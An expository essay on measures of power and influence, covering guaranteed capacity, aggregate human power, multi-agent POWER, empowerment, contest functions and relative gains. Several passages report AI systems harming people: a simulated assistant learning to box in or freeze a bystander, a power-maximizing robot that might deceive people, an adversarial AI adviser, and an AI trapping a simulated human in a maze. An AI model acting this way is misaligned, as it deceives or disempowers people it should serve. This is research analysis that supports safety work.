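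This order needs no prior because it holds for every possible set of values. Any measure that never falls when the set of futures expands will be consistent with it. If a change gives everyone new futures and takes away none of their old ones, we can say that everyone's power has grown without deciding which goals matter.

However, many situations can't be ranked this way. Oberman compares a wealthy person who is housebound with a poor person who can travel, each of whom can do something the other can't. Economic growth usually causes the same problem because it creates new ways to live and ends some old ones, as when a trade disappears or houses fill a quiet valley. If someone gains a thousand possible futures but loses one, this order can't rank their new situation against their previous situation.

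### What a person can guarantee

The futures a person can bring about also depend on what others do. Oberman therefore asks what the person could secure if the other party made the worst possible choices. For a utility function u, which assigns a value to each outcome, the guaranteed value is

W = max over the person's plans of [min over the other party's choices of u's expected total].

What someone can still achieve in this worst case is their guaranteed capacity.

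In Oberman's model, the other party is an AI system that can only give advice. The person follows the advice a fraction ε of the time and otherwise acts on their own plan. In his smallest example, the person repeatedly chooses between a hard task worth 1 and an easy alternative worth 0, and would always choose the hard task if left alone. An adviser that always recommends the easy alternative reduces the average value per round to 1 − ε, so someone who follows advice 30% of the time can guarantee only 0.7. The guarantee is still 0.7 even if the adviser always recommends the hard task and the person gets 1 every round. Oberman bases this on the republican idea of freedom, under which people are unfree if someone can interfere with them at will, even if nobody does.

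A small amount of influence can do a lot of harm if mistakes are permanent. Suppose each round counts for 10% less than the one before, and the person follows advice 5% of the time. In the repeated choice, the worst adviser reduces the total value the person gets by 5%. In another of Oberman's examples, following bad advice once leaves the person in a worthless state forever. With the same figures, that person loses 31% of the total value.

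Individual power and guaranteed capacity can differ widely when growth depends on a few suppliers. Suppose you can attain any of 1,024 goals with an AI service but only eight without it. The provider can withdraw the service but can do nothing worse. If the model predicts that the service will continue, your individual power is 10 bits, but your guaranteed capacity is only 3 bits, for the eight goals you could attain without it. If you forget how to manage without the service, you can guarantee even less. Oberman acknowledges this kind of decay but leaves it out of his model.

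The example of the three villages that want a bridge shows how far a guarantee can differ from a probability. With one crew each, a village can guarantee that there will be no bridge, because the others need its crew. With three crews each, it can guarantee that there will be one. With two crews each, it can guarantee neither, since the other two villages could build without it or could both refuse to help. Guaranteed capacity is therefore lowest with two crews, where the absolute Banzhaf measure is highest. The one-crew and three-crew cases can't be ranked against each other, because a village can guarantee a different outcome in each.

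The measure is useless for a society if it assumes the strict worst case. If everyone else combined against you, you could guarantee almost nothing, however rich the society became. Oberman avoids this by considering a single other party. With more parties, we would have to limit what we assume they might do, perhaps to what the law allows, and the result would depend on how well the law is enforced.

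### Combining several people's power

All these measures describe one person at a time. Heitzig and Potham also combine the individual figures into an aggregate for a population:

P = −log₂ (sum over all people of 2^(−ξI)).

The parameter ξ controls how much extra weight the least powerful people receive. The 2026 paper allows any positive value. An earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), recommends at least 1 and gives 1 as an example. With ξ = 1, each person adds to the sum one divided by the number of sure goals their power is worth. Someone with 3 bits adds 1/8 and someone with 10 bits adds only 1/1,024, so the sum depends mostly on the people with the least power.

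Suppose A and B start with 3 bits each.

| Change | A (bits) | B (bits) | Plain sum | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 3 | 6 | 2.00 |
| Both gain equally | 4 | 4 | 8 | 3.00 |
| Both gain, A far more | 10 | 4 | 14 | 3.98 |
| Only A gains | 10 | 3 | 13 | 2.99 |
| A gains and B loses | 10 | 2 | 12 | 1.99 |
| Transfer | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1.68 |

When A rises to 10 bits and B falls to 2, the plain sum doubles from 6 to 12, although B can attain only half as many goals as before. P falls slightly, from 2 to 1.99, and no further gain by A could lift it above 2. If B instead stays at 3 bits or rises to 4, P goes up. In these cases, P rises when growth leaves nobody worse off and falls when someone loses.

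P doesn't always fall when one person loses power while others gain it. If B falls only to 2.5 bits while A rises to 10, P rises to 2.49. The problem is worse in larger groups. Three people with 3 bits each have a P of 1.42. If one of them falls to 2 bits and the other two rise to 10, P rises to 1.99. Since P increases with each person's power, a fall in P within a fixed group proves that somebody has lost power, but somebody may also have lost power when P rises.

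A higher ξ gives more protection. Heitzig and Potham prove that if everyone has 1 bit, no gains to 2^ξ − 1 or fewer others can outweigh one person's loss of that bit. The same calculation applies to a one-bit loss whenever everyone starts at the same level. Protecting one member of a group of 100 in this way requires a ξ of at least 6.6, and protecting one member of a population of a million requires about 20. It would be simpler to report each person's level and see who has lost.

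The aggregate also does not account for the gap between A and B. When A has 10 bits and B has 3, A can attain 128 times as many goals as B, yet P is almost a full bit higher than when they were equal. Heitzig and Potham intended something close to this. Because their main concern is people who have too little power, one of their conditions is that adding a person with unlimited power must leave P unchanged. P rises when power is transferred from the stronger to the weaker, but it never falls merely because the strongest become stronger.

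The gap does affect P if it takes options away from someone in the world model. If one of B's eight goals is to buy the only house for sale on a lake, and A can now outbid B, then B has seven goals left, or 2.81 bits. A model that omitted the auction would miss this loss. Heitzig and Potham note that they haven't investigated people's ability to influence one another's power, so whoever builds the model has to include such effects.

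P also falls as a population grows. One person with 3 bits has a P of 3, two such people have a P of 2, and a hundred have a P of −3.64. Comparing a society with its past therefore requires a correction for population, such as averaging the terms instead of summing them.

### Which goals count

The number of goals depends on how finely we describe them. Suppose one of a person's eight goals is to travel abroad, and we replace it with separate goals for visiting each of 57 countries. The person now has 64 goals and 6 bits instead of 3, although nothing in the world has changed. If we divided every goal into eight, everyone would gain 3 bits and comparisons would be unaffected. But Heitzig and Potham warn that uneven division can distort the measure, by mistake or through deliberate manipulation.

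Counting also treats all goals as equally important. If someone who can reach eight goals loses the ability to find a job but gains a thousand new films to choose from, their count rises to 1,007 and their measured capacity rises from 3 bits to almost 10. This matters for AI-driven growth, which could multiply some kinds of choice very quickly while removing a few that people depend on.

Heitzig and Potham also consider making every state in the world model a goal instead, so that nobody has to write a list. The result then depends on how much detail the model includes about each part of life. They also suggest weighting goals by how likely people are to have them, which would reduce the importance of the films. But those weights are a prior, so they are open to the same objection as Turner and colleagues' distribution of reward functions.

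### Imperfect choices and comparisons between people

Individual power takes into account that people don't always find the option that serves their goal. Suppose one option on a menu is right for a person, and they are ten times as likely to pick it as any particular wrong one. With two options, they choose correctly 91% of the time and have 0.73 bits of power. With nine, they choose correctly 56% of the time and have 1.47 bits, the maximum for any number of options. With 50, they choose correctly only 17% of the time and have 0.52 bits. Adding options can therefore reduce a person's individual power, even though every distinguishable option increases their empowerment.

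Good advice has the opposite effect. If an AI assistant makes the right option a hundred times as likely as any wrong one, the person with 50 options has 4.49 bits, a gain that lasts only as long as the advice stays good.

These figures are only as accurate as the model of human behaviour behind them. The 2025 version of Heitzig and Potham's work allows for habits, social norms and people's beliefs about what others will do. Heitzig and Potham recognize that a robot trying to increase human power might mislead people about one another's behaviour if false beliefs helped them to coordinate. A society could therefore score higher because its members were deceived.

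Probabilities make comparisons between people easier in one respect. Each capability lies between 0 and 1, so nobody can dominate the total by caring enormously about their goals, as they could if we added up satisfaction. But two people who are certain to reach eight goals each count as equally powerful, even if one person's goals include food, shelter and medical care and the other's are eight holidays. A group will also appear more powerful if researchers know more about its aims and list them in greater detail.

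Shares calculated from these levels also depend on the scale used. When A has 10 bits and B has 3, B has 23% of the bits but only 0.8% of the attainable goals. We would have to justify choosing one scale over the other before reporting either figure as B's share of influence.

### Measuring a whole society

Channel capacity is notoriously demanding to compute, according to *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021), and researchers usually approximate it. An agent with ten possible actions at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ sequences of actions to consider. Heitzig and Potham's formulas are easier to approximate because they consist of sums and averages, which a computer can estimate from samples. But applying them to a country would still require a model of how each person would pursue every goal on the list and how everyone else would respond.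 Their 2026 paper works through small hypothetical cases and leaves large-scale methods and tests with real people to later research.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a more practical measure for the users of an AI system. It requires two statistics from records of use: how often users reach their goal, and how many of the listed goals an average interaction satisfies, whether or not the user wanted them. With four possible goals and an average of one satisfied per interaction, chance alone would satisfy a given goal 25% of the time. If users succeed 90% of the time, the outcomes must contain at least 1.37 bits of information about what they wanted. At a 50% success rate, the minimum is 0.21 bits.

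The minimum can't replace the success rate. If users never succeeded, the minimum would be 0.42 bits, higher than at a 50% success rate, because a system that reliably frustrates people also responds to what they want. The records must also include what each user was trying to do, and they omit goals that people have already given up.

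## How one agent's gain can reduce another's capacity

Capacity measures have no fixed total, so one agent's gain doesn't automatically lower another's measured capacity. But one agent's actions can still take options away from others. If A outbids B for the only house for sale on a lake, B's measured capacity may fall because B has lost the chance to buy the house, not because of how we calculate capacity.

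### POWER with several players

Turner and colleagues defined POWER, an agent's average best result across many possible goals, for a single agent. Writing as midco and TurnTrout (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, Jacob Stavrianos and Alex Turner extended it to several players. In their example of a team project, you can get the best possible result if your teammates do whatever you ask, and very little if they spend the meeting breaking your laptop. Their definition therefore takes the other players' behaviour as given:

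POWER(i, σ) = average over player i's possible goals of [max over i's actions of i's expected reward, given the others' strategies].

Here σ is the list of all players' strategies. Turner first considered measuring what a player can enforce against everyone else's best efforts, which is close to guaranteed capacity, but decided this wasn't quite right.

The theorem concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number, c. In such a game, the players' POWERs add up to at least c, and to exactly c only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

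A player's POWER is the reward from their best reply to the others, so it can't be less than the reward they actually expect. The expected rewards add up to c, so the POWERs add up to c or more. The two sums are equal only in a Nash equilibrium, where every player is already making a best reply.

Suppose A and B each secretly choose heads or tails. A wins £1 if the choices match, and B wins £1 if they differ, so c is 1. A does best by copying B's more likely choice, so A's POWER is the probability that B makes that choice. B does best by choosing the opposite of A's more likely choice, so B's POWER is the probability that A makes that choice.

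| How they choose | A's POWER | B's POWER | Sum | A's average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose heads | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A always chooses heads, B tosses a coin | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Both choose heads 75% of the time | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.625 |
| Both toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

When both players always choose heads, A wins every time, but B could win every time by switching to tails. Their POWER adds up to 2 because the sum counts the same pound once for each player. If B instead chooses by tossing a coin, B's POWER stays at 1 and A's falls to 0.5. A player who plays better takes away the other's chance to exploit mistakes but doesn't raise their own POWER.

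If the prize is fixed, a change in the rules that favours A at equilibrium must hurt B. Suppose A gets half of the pound when A chooses heads and B chooses tails. At the new equilibrium, A's POWER is 2/3 and B's is 1/3. But if the prize doubles to £2, both players' POWERs double, even though the new game is also constant-sum. Two players can therefore be complete opponents in every round and both gain POWER over time, as long as the prize grows.

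### Is the theorem obvious?

The commenter adamShimi found the result "pretty obvious", since playing a constant-sum game better leaves the other players less room to get what they want. Turner replied that he had wrongly expected the sum to be constant whatever the players did. He was also excited that they could use the notion of power from the single-agent results to prove an intuition about conflicting goals, that beyond some point one person's gain in power means a loss for others. After rereading the proof, adamShimi said he had missed why the sum can exceed c, and he became a little more enthusiastic.

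The objection is still partly right. The theorem assumes that rewards have a fixed total and derives a fixed total of POWER at equilibrium, so it can't show whether any real situation has these fixed totals. It is more useful for showing that total POWER can vary even under pure competition when somebody plays badly.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, disliked the implication that the players have the most power when they all play badly. He suggested defining "useful power" as a player's share of the total. Turner objected that this would force a varying quantity to have a constant sum, "which seems misleading". In the coin game, using shares would solve Kokotajlo's problem, because each player has 50% whether both always choose heads or both toss coins. But the shares would also stay at 50% if the prize doubled. We can avoid both problems by comparing POWER only at equilibrium, where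 it excludes the effect of bad play but still increases with the prize.

### Shared and unrelated goals

Games in which all players get the same reward are the opposite extreme from constant-sum games. midco and TurnTrout suspected, but did not prove, that everyone's POWER is as high as it could be in these games. A variant of the coin game shows that this depends on coordination. Suppose A and B each win £1 if their choices match. Each has a POWER of 1 if both always choose heads, but only 0.5 if both toss coins. Tossing coins is also an equilibrium, because neither can do better by changing alone. If they agreed on heads instead, each would double their POWER without reducing the other's.

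Cooperation can also make people more vulnerable to one another. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, measure one agent's power over another by how much it could reduce the other's reward by acting against it for one step. In their example, two players who trust each other get 3 each, but either could attack and leave both with nothing. A player who defends instead is sure of 2. If both switch from defending to trusting, each gains 1, and each gives the other the power to take away 3. POWER doesn't reflect this risk because it takes the other player's cooperation as given.

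Most people's goals are neither opposed nor identical. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, studied unrelated goals by placing a simulated human and a simulated AI in a maze of 31 cells. The human first learned to pursue various random goals, and the AI then learned to pursue its own random goals given the human's behaviour. Across all 961 pairs of positions, the two agents' POWERs had a correlation of −0.54 when both cared mostly about the next step, and −0.32 when both were far-sighted. Positions that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less, even though the agents could pass through each other. This is probably because each goal depended on both agents' positions, so the AI could bring about combinations that the human didn't want.

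When the agents could no longer occupy the same cell, both correlations became −0.45. The short-sighted agents now both benefited from keeping apart, which made their POWERs less opposed. The far-sighted AI had the most POWER where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor, which made its POWER and the human's more opposed. Physical contact can therefore make agents' interests more or less opposed, depending on how far ahead they plan. However, these figures compare positions in a fixed maze, so they don't show what happens to the human as the AI becomes more capable. They probably also overstate the human's losses, because the human never adapts to the AI.

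### When agents interfere with each other

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* models a conflict that doesn't depend on anyone's goals. Empowerment treats an agent's actions as a signal to its own future. With several agents, each one's actions reach the others' futures as noise, which makes it harder for them to control what happens. In the simplest case of the paper's formula, an agent's empowerment is

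E = ½ log₂(1 + S/(N + J)),

where S is the strength of the agent's own effect on its future, N is background noise and J is interference from other agents.

In the following hypothetical example, A and B each start with a strength of 15 over their own future and 4 over the other's, and the background noise is 1.

| Situation | A (bits) | B (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| No interference | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Interference | 1.00 | 1.00 |
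| Interference, both ten times as strong | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Interference, only B ten times as strong | 0.22 | 2.48 |
| Interference, A twice as strong and B ten times | 0.40 | 2.07 |

In the last row, A has twice the strength it started with but 60% less empowerment, because B's interference has grown faster. Although both gained resources, only B gained capacity. Equal growth also helps little when the agents interfere with each other. A tenfold increase in strength raises each agent from 1 bit to 1.11, and further equal growth could not lift them above about 1.12. Without interference, the same increase would raise each from 2 bits to 3.62. When interference is much greater than background noise, an agent's empowerment depends almost entirely on its strength relative to the other's. An absolute measure can therefore behave like a relative one, but only when agents interfere with each other.

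The paper simulates this with two pendulums whose tips are joined by an elastic tendon. Each agent can turn only its own pendulum and tries to maximize its own empowerment. If one agent is much stronger, it usually swings its pendulum upright and keeps it there, and the tendon restricts the weaker agent. If the agents are similarly strong, both can keep their pendulums upright and have high empowerment, though each generally has less than a dominant agent would.

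A stronger agent can increase or reduce another agent's capacity, depending partly on the stronger agent's aims. When the right-hand agent tries to maximize the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own, the left-hand agent can stand upright with less strength than it would need alone. This becomes easier as the right-hand agent gets stronger.

The same paper simulates flocks whose members control their own direction. In a flock of 100, the researchers made one member the leader and had the others maximize the leader's empowerment. The leader's empowerment rose, and the leader flew against the rest of the flock, which aligned and gave up its own freedom of direction. This is concentration in absolute terms, since the leader gained capacity while the others lost it.

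### An assistant, its user and a bystander

An assistant can take capacity from someone without intending to. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated small grids containing a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal, score a point for reaching it and then usually receive a new one. Neither one's score depends on the other's. Walls and movable boxes can block their way. The assistant doesn't know anyone's goals and learns by trial and error to maximize the user's empowerment.

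Yang and colleagues use a simpler version of empowerment, which measures how much knowing an agent's actions helps predict where it ends up, without searching for the most informative pattern of actions. They count an assistant as disempowering the bystander if the bystander's total empowerment over time is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random.

The experiment covered 400 random layouts of 5 × 5 cells, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do and exactly what it maximized. More capable assistants didn't always do more harm.

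The losses came from particular features of the grids. In one layout, the assistant pushes a box that then blocks the bystander's only way out of a narrow hallway, and never pulls it back. The assistant could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside, so the user's gain didn't require the bystander's loss. In other cases the assistant stood in the bystander's way. Some assistants could freeze the bystander for four steps, and in one layout the assistant learned to do this increasingly often during training. Nobody had rewarded it for harming the bystander, but a frozen bystander presumably interferes less with the user.

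To test whether these losses came from people's conflicting goals, Yang and colleagues made 110 versions of one layout. They moved the goal and a key that the agents had to collect first, but kept the walls, boxes and starting positions the same. In 106 versions, the assistant increased the user's empowerment and reduced the bystander's, even when the two had different goals. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, which kept the assistant from blocking the hallway with the box. The loss therefore depended on the bottleneck and on whether the assistant could block it.

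They also prove a general condition for disempowerment. Some of the assistant's actions help the user and hurt the bystander. If the assistant chooses these often enough that the bystander's losses from them exceed any gains elsewhere, the bystander loses overall. For example, if the assistant takes ten more such actions than a random assistant would, each reducing the bystander's capacity by at least 0.2 bits, the losses total at least 2 bits, and gains of up to 1.5 bits elsewhere would not offset them. Like the constant-sum theorem, this does little more than add up gains and losses, and it doesn't predict which situations contain such actions.

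### Maximizing the sum of both people's empowerment

An obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them (an appendix to one version of the paper gives 51 layouts, or 48%) and showed no significant change on average in the rest. The increases were small, averaging about 2% above the level with a random assistant. Across all 106 layouts, the bystander scored more points than with the original assistant, and the user scored fewer.

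Whether this counts as a trade-off depends on the comparison. The new assistant shifted benefits from the user to the bystander, compared with the assistant that served only the user. But both people had more empowerment and scored more points with the new assistant than with a random one, in the one layout for which Yang and colleagues report that comparison.

Adding the two figures doesn't always protect the bystander, because a large gain for the user can outweigh the bystander's loss. The aggregate that Heitzig and Potham propose would protect the bystander more, since it gives extra weight to whoever has less power. Either approach requires the assistant to know who the bystanders are and what they can do, which is harder in a city than on a grid with one bystander.

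### How common such losses are

These experiments show that one agent's gain can reduce another's capacity even without any normalization, but the rates of 27% to 96% don't measure how often this happens in society. The random layouts started the user where boxes could trap them, and a grid of 25 cells leaves little room to walk around an obstacle. Any fall in the bystander's empowerment, however small, counts as disempowerment. The bystander also plans routes by a fixed method, whereas a real person might learn to avoid the assistant, complain about it or get their own assistant.

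*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, looked for signs of a different kind of loss, in which the assistants disempower the people using them. Severe cases were a small percentage, but there are so many conversations that thousands of potentially disempowering ones take place every day. The researchers left for future work how users might disempower one another through AI, which is closer to what happened to the bystander on the grid.

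## Contests in which relative strength decides

When two agents interfere with each other strongly, even an absolute measure such as empowerment depends mostly on their relative strength. In a contest, where parties want incompatible things, relative strength can matter from the start. If two companies on opposite sides of a bill both double their lobbying budgets, the legislature will still either pass the bill or reject it, and neither company necessarily gains influence over the outcome. Such cases are the best argument for measuring influence as a share.

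### From resources to chances of winning

A contest success function is a formula that turns the resources of rival parties into their chances of winning. Each party's chance rises with its own effort and falls with its rivals' efforts. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya's *Contest Functions* lists applications that include advertising, lobbying, lawsuits, patent races, sport and war.

The economist Gordon Tullock used what is now the most common version, the ratio form, to study competition for government favours. With two parties, the first party's chance is

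p₁ = C₁^m / (C₁^m + C₂^m),

where C₁ and C₂ are the resources that the parties commit, and m determines how much an advantage counts. If m is 1, a party's chance of winning equals its share of the resources. A party with 2 units against 1 wins two times in three. If m is 3, it wins eight times in nine.

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that success might depend on the difference between the parties' resources instead. His difference form uses a logistic curve:

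p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(k(C₂ − C₁))),

where k determines how much each unit of advantage counts. The table compares the two forms for rivals A and B, with m and k both equal to 1.

| Resources of A and B | A's share | A's chance, ratio form | A's chance, difference form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 67% | 0.667 | 0.731 |
| 4 and 2 | 67% | 0.667 | 0.881 |
| 8 and 4 | 67% | 0.667 | 0.982 |
| 4 and 3 | 57% | 0.571 | 0.731 |
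| 10 and 8 | 56% | 0.556 | 0.881 |

When A and B double their resources from 2 and 1 to 4 and 2, B's chance of winning stays at one in three under the ratio form but falls from 0.269 to 0.119 under the difference form. Under the difference form, then, A can become more dominant while its share of resources stays constant. This can happen even when A's share falls. In the last row, B has eight times its original resources and A only five times, yet A wins more often under the difference form than it did at the start.

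Jia and colleagues show how each form can arise when each side's performance depends on effort and luck, and the better performance wins. For suitable distributions of luck, adding luck to effort produces the difference form, and multiplying effort by luck produces the ratio form. As efforts grow, luck that stays the same size therefore matters less, but luck that grows with effort does not. A storm that drowns 1,000 of one side's soldiers can decide a battle between armies of about 10,000, but is unlikely to decide one between armies of about a million. An epidemic that kills a tenth of one side's soldiers matters as much at either size.

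Hirshleifer chose between the forms on other grounds. He expected the ratio form to suit battles on open ground with full information, and the difference form to suit wars with refuges, poor information and tired victors. Under the ratio form, a side that commits nothing loses everything to a rival that commits anything. Under the difference form, it keeps some chance of winning or some part of the prize. A country that surrenders, for example, may keep something because the victor finds it costly to find and seize all the spoils. He also thought that extra forces help most when the two sides are nearly equal, which fits the difference form. Under the ratio form with m equal to 3, they help most when a side has 79 units to its rival's 100.

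The warning about growing dominance assumes that k stays the same as resources grow. If k halved whenever both sides doubled their resources, A's chance would stay at 0.731. The result also depends on whether we count money or effective strength as the resource. Suppose each doubling of a campaign's budget adds one unit of effective strength. Budgets of £2 million and £1 million then differ by one unit of strength, and so do budgets of £4 million and £2 million. The difference form applied to strength is then the same as the ratio form applied to money.

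### Draws and barriers

Some contests may have no winner. For these, Jia and colleagues describe a formula whose simplest version gives A a C₁/(s + C₁ + C₂) chance of winning, where s is a constant. They suggest thinking of s as the fixed effort of a third contestant, Nature, which wins whenever there is a draw.

Two firms are trying to patent the same drug, and both may fail. If A has 2 units of resources, B has 1 and s is 1, A succeeds with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.25. If both double their resources, their chances rise to 0.571 and 0.286, because it becomes less likely that both fail. But if they keep growing at the same rate, A's chance can never exceed two thirds, or B's one third. Growth helps both firms while the main obstacle is developing the drug. Once it is almost certain that one of them will succeed, their chances depend almost entirely on their relative strength.

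How much a party has matters even more when an action takes a fixed quantity of resources, regardless of what others have. Suppose the action takes 100 units. A party with 1% of a total of 5,000 has 50 units and can't do it. If the total grows to 40,000 and the party's share falls to 0.5%, the party has 200 units and can. The action might be starting a newspaper or building a weapon, so a falling share doesn't show that a party has become less capable or less dangerous.

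However, some barriers rise with the total. A newspaper may need 100 units to be noticed among its competitors when the total is 5,000. If that barrier stays at 2% of the total, it rises to 800 units when the total reaches 40,000. The party, which grows from 50 units to 200, then goes from having half of what it needs to having a quarter.

### How much growth goes into the contest

Parties that become twice as rich don't necessarily put twice as much into fighting each other. Hirshleifer assumes that each side chooses its effort to maximize its chance of winning times the value of the prize, minus the cost of the effort. Under the ratio form with m equal to 1 and a prize worth 100 to each side, each side commits 25, wins half the time, and comes out 25 ahead on average. If they could trust each other to commit only 1, each would come out 49 ahead on average.

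If both sides grow richer but the prize is still worth 100, they still commit 25 each and can spend the rest on things that nobody disputes. Their shares decide the contest, but each side can do more outside it because it has more in total. If the value of the prize doubles, each side's commitment doubles to 50.

Growth can also start contests. Under the ratio form, two rivals never leave a prize undisputed, because the smallest effort by one side would raise its chance of winning from a half to certainty. Under the difference form, both may commit nothing. In Hirshleifer's example, with k equal to 0.04 and a prize worth 100, neither side gains by committing anything if the other commits nothing. But if the prize were worth 200, one side could commit 44 units, raise its chance to 0.85 and end up about 27 units better off than under peace.

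One side may also commit nothing even though it could compete. When the prize is worth 400 to A and 100 to B, A commits about 66 units and B commits none, but B still wins 6.7% of the time. Someone who looked only at how much each side committed might conclude that B had no interest in the outcome.

### Political influence as a positional good

*More on Positional Goods* (Brighouse 2004) introduces a paper by Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift on goods whose absolute value to their owners depends on the owners' place in the distribution. *Priority and Position* (Freiman 2014) illustrates such goods with the soprano Maria Callas, who demanded one dollar more than an opera house's second-highest-paid singer. Doubling all the singers' fees would not change their ranking. Freiman quotes Brighouse and Swift's conclusion that growth cannot improve the position of those who have less of a positional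 good, because giving more to some means giving less to others.

Political power is a standard example. Freiman notes that doubling everyone's votes gives no more power to those who have fewer. He infers that the total amount of political power is fixed, but changing the voting rule can increase the total, as it does when the committee of seven replaces unanimity with majority rule.

The philosopher John Rawls applies different standards to wealth and politics. In *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, he judges inequality in income and wealth by the amount the least advantaged have, and allows it if they would have even less without it. For the political liberties alone, he requires that their worth be roughly equal for all citizens, so that everyone has a fair opportunity to hold office and influence decisions. He treats these liberties differently because the political process has "limited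 space", which allows people with greater means to combine and exclude those with less.

A legislature with time for 50 bills a year still has time for only 50 if every group triples its lobbying budget. Suppose economic growth makes ninety people richer but makes ten others far richer. This might satisfy Rawls's standard for wealth, if the ninety could not have done better with less inequality. It could still violate his standard for politics if the ten used their new wealth to crowd the ninety out. Rawls doubted that permissible economic inequalities would reliably be small enough to prevent this. He suggested keeping political parties independent of concentrated private wealth and funding much of campaigning with public money.

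Tyssedal (2026), in *What is a positional good*, prefers the older definition by Fred Hirsch, who coined the term for scarce goods in fixed or nearly fixed supply. Hirsch's definition makes it clearer why influence is positional, because relative position matters when the number of bills, offices or seats can't grow with demand. The argument might fail where that number can grow. Freiman makes a similar point about education, which many philosophers consider positional because employers compare applicants. Suppose that reducing the education of the best educated opens five jobs to people with less schooling but prevents the creation of six others. The less educated then lose overall, because the number of jobs was never fixed. Similarly, letting local councils decide more matters might give more citizens a chance to get their way, unless the same groups win everywhere.

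Democratic theorists disagree about whether people are entitled to an equal say or only to enough of a say. When a contest is close to winner-takes-all, the two standards are nearly the same. If two people decide by majority and one has 51% of the votes, the other has no more influence with 49% than with 1%. Giving some citizens a second vote may also mark the others as inferior, even if it changes few results. Both points suggest that equality of influence matters more than its amount.

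But unequal votes don't always mean unequal influence, as Napel's council of three shows. Equality alone is also too weak a standard, because a country where nobody can vote is as equal in this respect as one where everybody can. Rawls's requirement avoids this problem by guaranteeing both the political liberties and their roughly equal worth.

### Relative gains among states

Realists, who emphasize that no higher authority protects states from one another, apply similar reasoning to international politics. Among them, Robert Gilpin treated power among states as a fixed sum, and John Mearsheimer, whom Read quotes, holds that every state aims to maximize its share of world power. Joseph Grieco defended the related claim that states often refuse to cooperate because they fear that others will gain more. Liberal theorists reply that states mainly want to do well themselves, whatever others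 gain.

Suppose states A and B have 100 units of power each, and a trade agreement would add 10 to A and 6 to B. If they are the only states, the agreement reduces B's share from 50% to 49.1%, so a government that cared only about its share would refuse. If a third state also has 100 units, B's share rises from 33.3% to 33.5%. With five equal states, it rises from 20% to 20.5%. In both cases B gains share even though A gains more, because the states outside the agreement lose share.

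This fits the conclusion of *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more. With four states, the two outsiders might sign a similar agreement of their own, leaving B with 24.5% of the total, down from 25%. But if B refused to sign while the other pair went ahead, it would have only 24.0%.

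Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, disputes the claim that having more states weakens concern about relative gains, arguing that the claim relies on two inaccurate assumptions. The example above also treats every state as an equal threat to B. If only A could invade, B may take little comfort from the other states' shares.

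Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced states' concern for relative gains to the constraints they face, especially whether using force is worthwhile. Earlier theorists had traced the debate over relative gains to different assumptions about what states want. Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, illustrates Powell's idea by comparing states with firms. Economists assume that a firm maximizes profit whether it has many competitors or none, and they attribute differences in its behaviour to the market it is in. Similarly, a state that wants only to do well for itself may still worry about a rival's gains if the rival could use them in a war.

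A contest success function shows how large this worry should be. Suppose A and B are the only states and expect to fight over a territory, and the ratio form with m equal to 1 gives each state's chance of winning. The agreement reduces B's chance from 50% to 49.1%. If the territory is worth 200 units, B loses an average of 1.9 units from its lower chance of winning but gains 6 from trade, so it should sign. If the territory is worth more than 648 units, B should refuse, even though it cares only about its own total.

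If the chance of war is only 10%, B should sign unless the territory is worth more than 6,480 units. If war is certain but m is 3, so that a small advantage counts for more, the limit falls to about 216. Relative gains therefore matter less when war is unlikely or too costly to be worth fighting, when little is at stake, or when a small lead in resources makes little difference to who wins. They also matter less if a state can't easily turn its gains from trade into military strength.

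In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist arguments, and that Powell's model, though constructive, left out other reasons for states to care about relative gains. Even if Grieco was right, Powell's approach makes this concern a variable we can try to explain instead of a permanent feature of states.

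Miller argues that the debate is misconceived because any good worth fighting over must be divided, and a larger part for one side is a smaller part for the other. His example is the 1993 agreement in which China and India reaffirmed the status quo on their disputed border. He counts this as a relative loss for India, which had wanted more, and regards any later goodwill as a separate benefit. He is right about the land, but a government deciding whether to sign has to consider both the land and the goodwill. It may reasonably accept less land than it wants in return for trade and a lower risk of war.

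Military strength can affect such divisions without a war. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models two states whose arms influence both how they settle disputed issues and whether they can deter or conquer each other. A state that spends more on deterrence gains less from continued peace, which creates a feedback loop that makes arming more costly for both. If both states increase their arms in proportion, their shares of military power stay the same, but each has less left for everything else.

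### Choosing what to compare

Whether to compare levels or shares depends on whether others contest the decisions and on how resources turn into success. Suppose that each of the two groups from the first example acts as a single party and triples its resources, so that the ten go from 20 units to 60 and the ninety from 80 to 240.

| How resources lead to success | The ten before | The ten after | What to compare |
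|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 20 units of work | 60 units of work | Levels |
| Fixed barrier of 50 units | Cannot act | Can act | Level with the barrier |
| Contest, ratio form, m = 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Shares |
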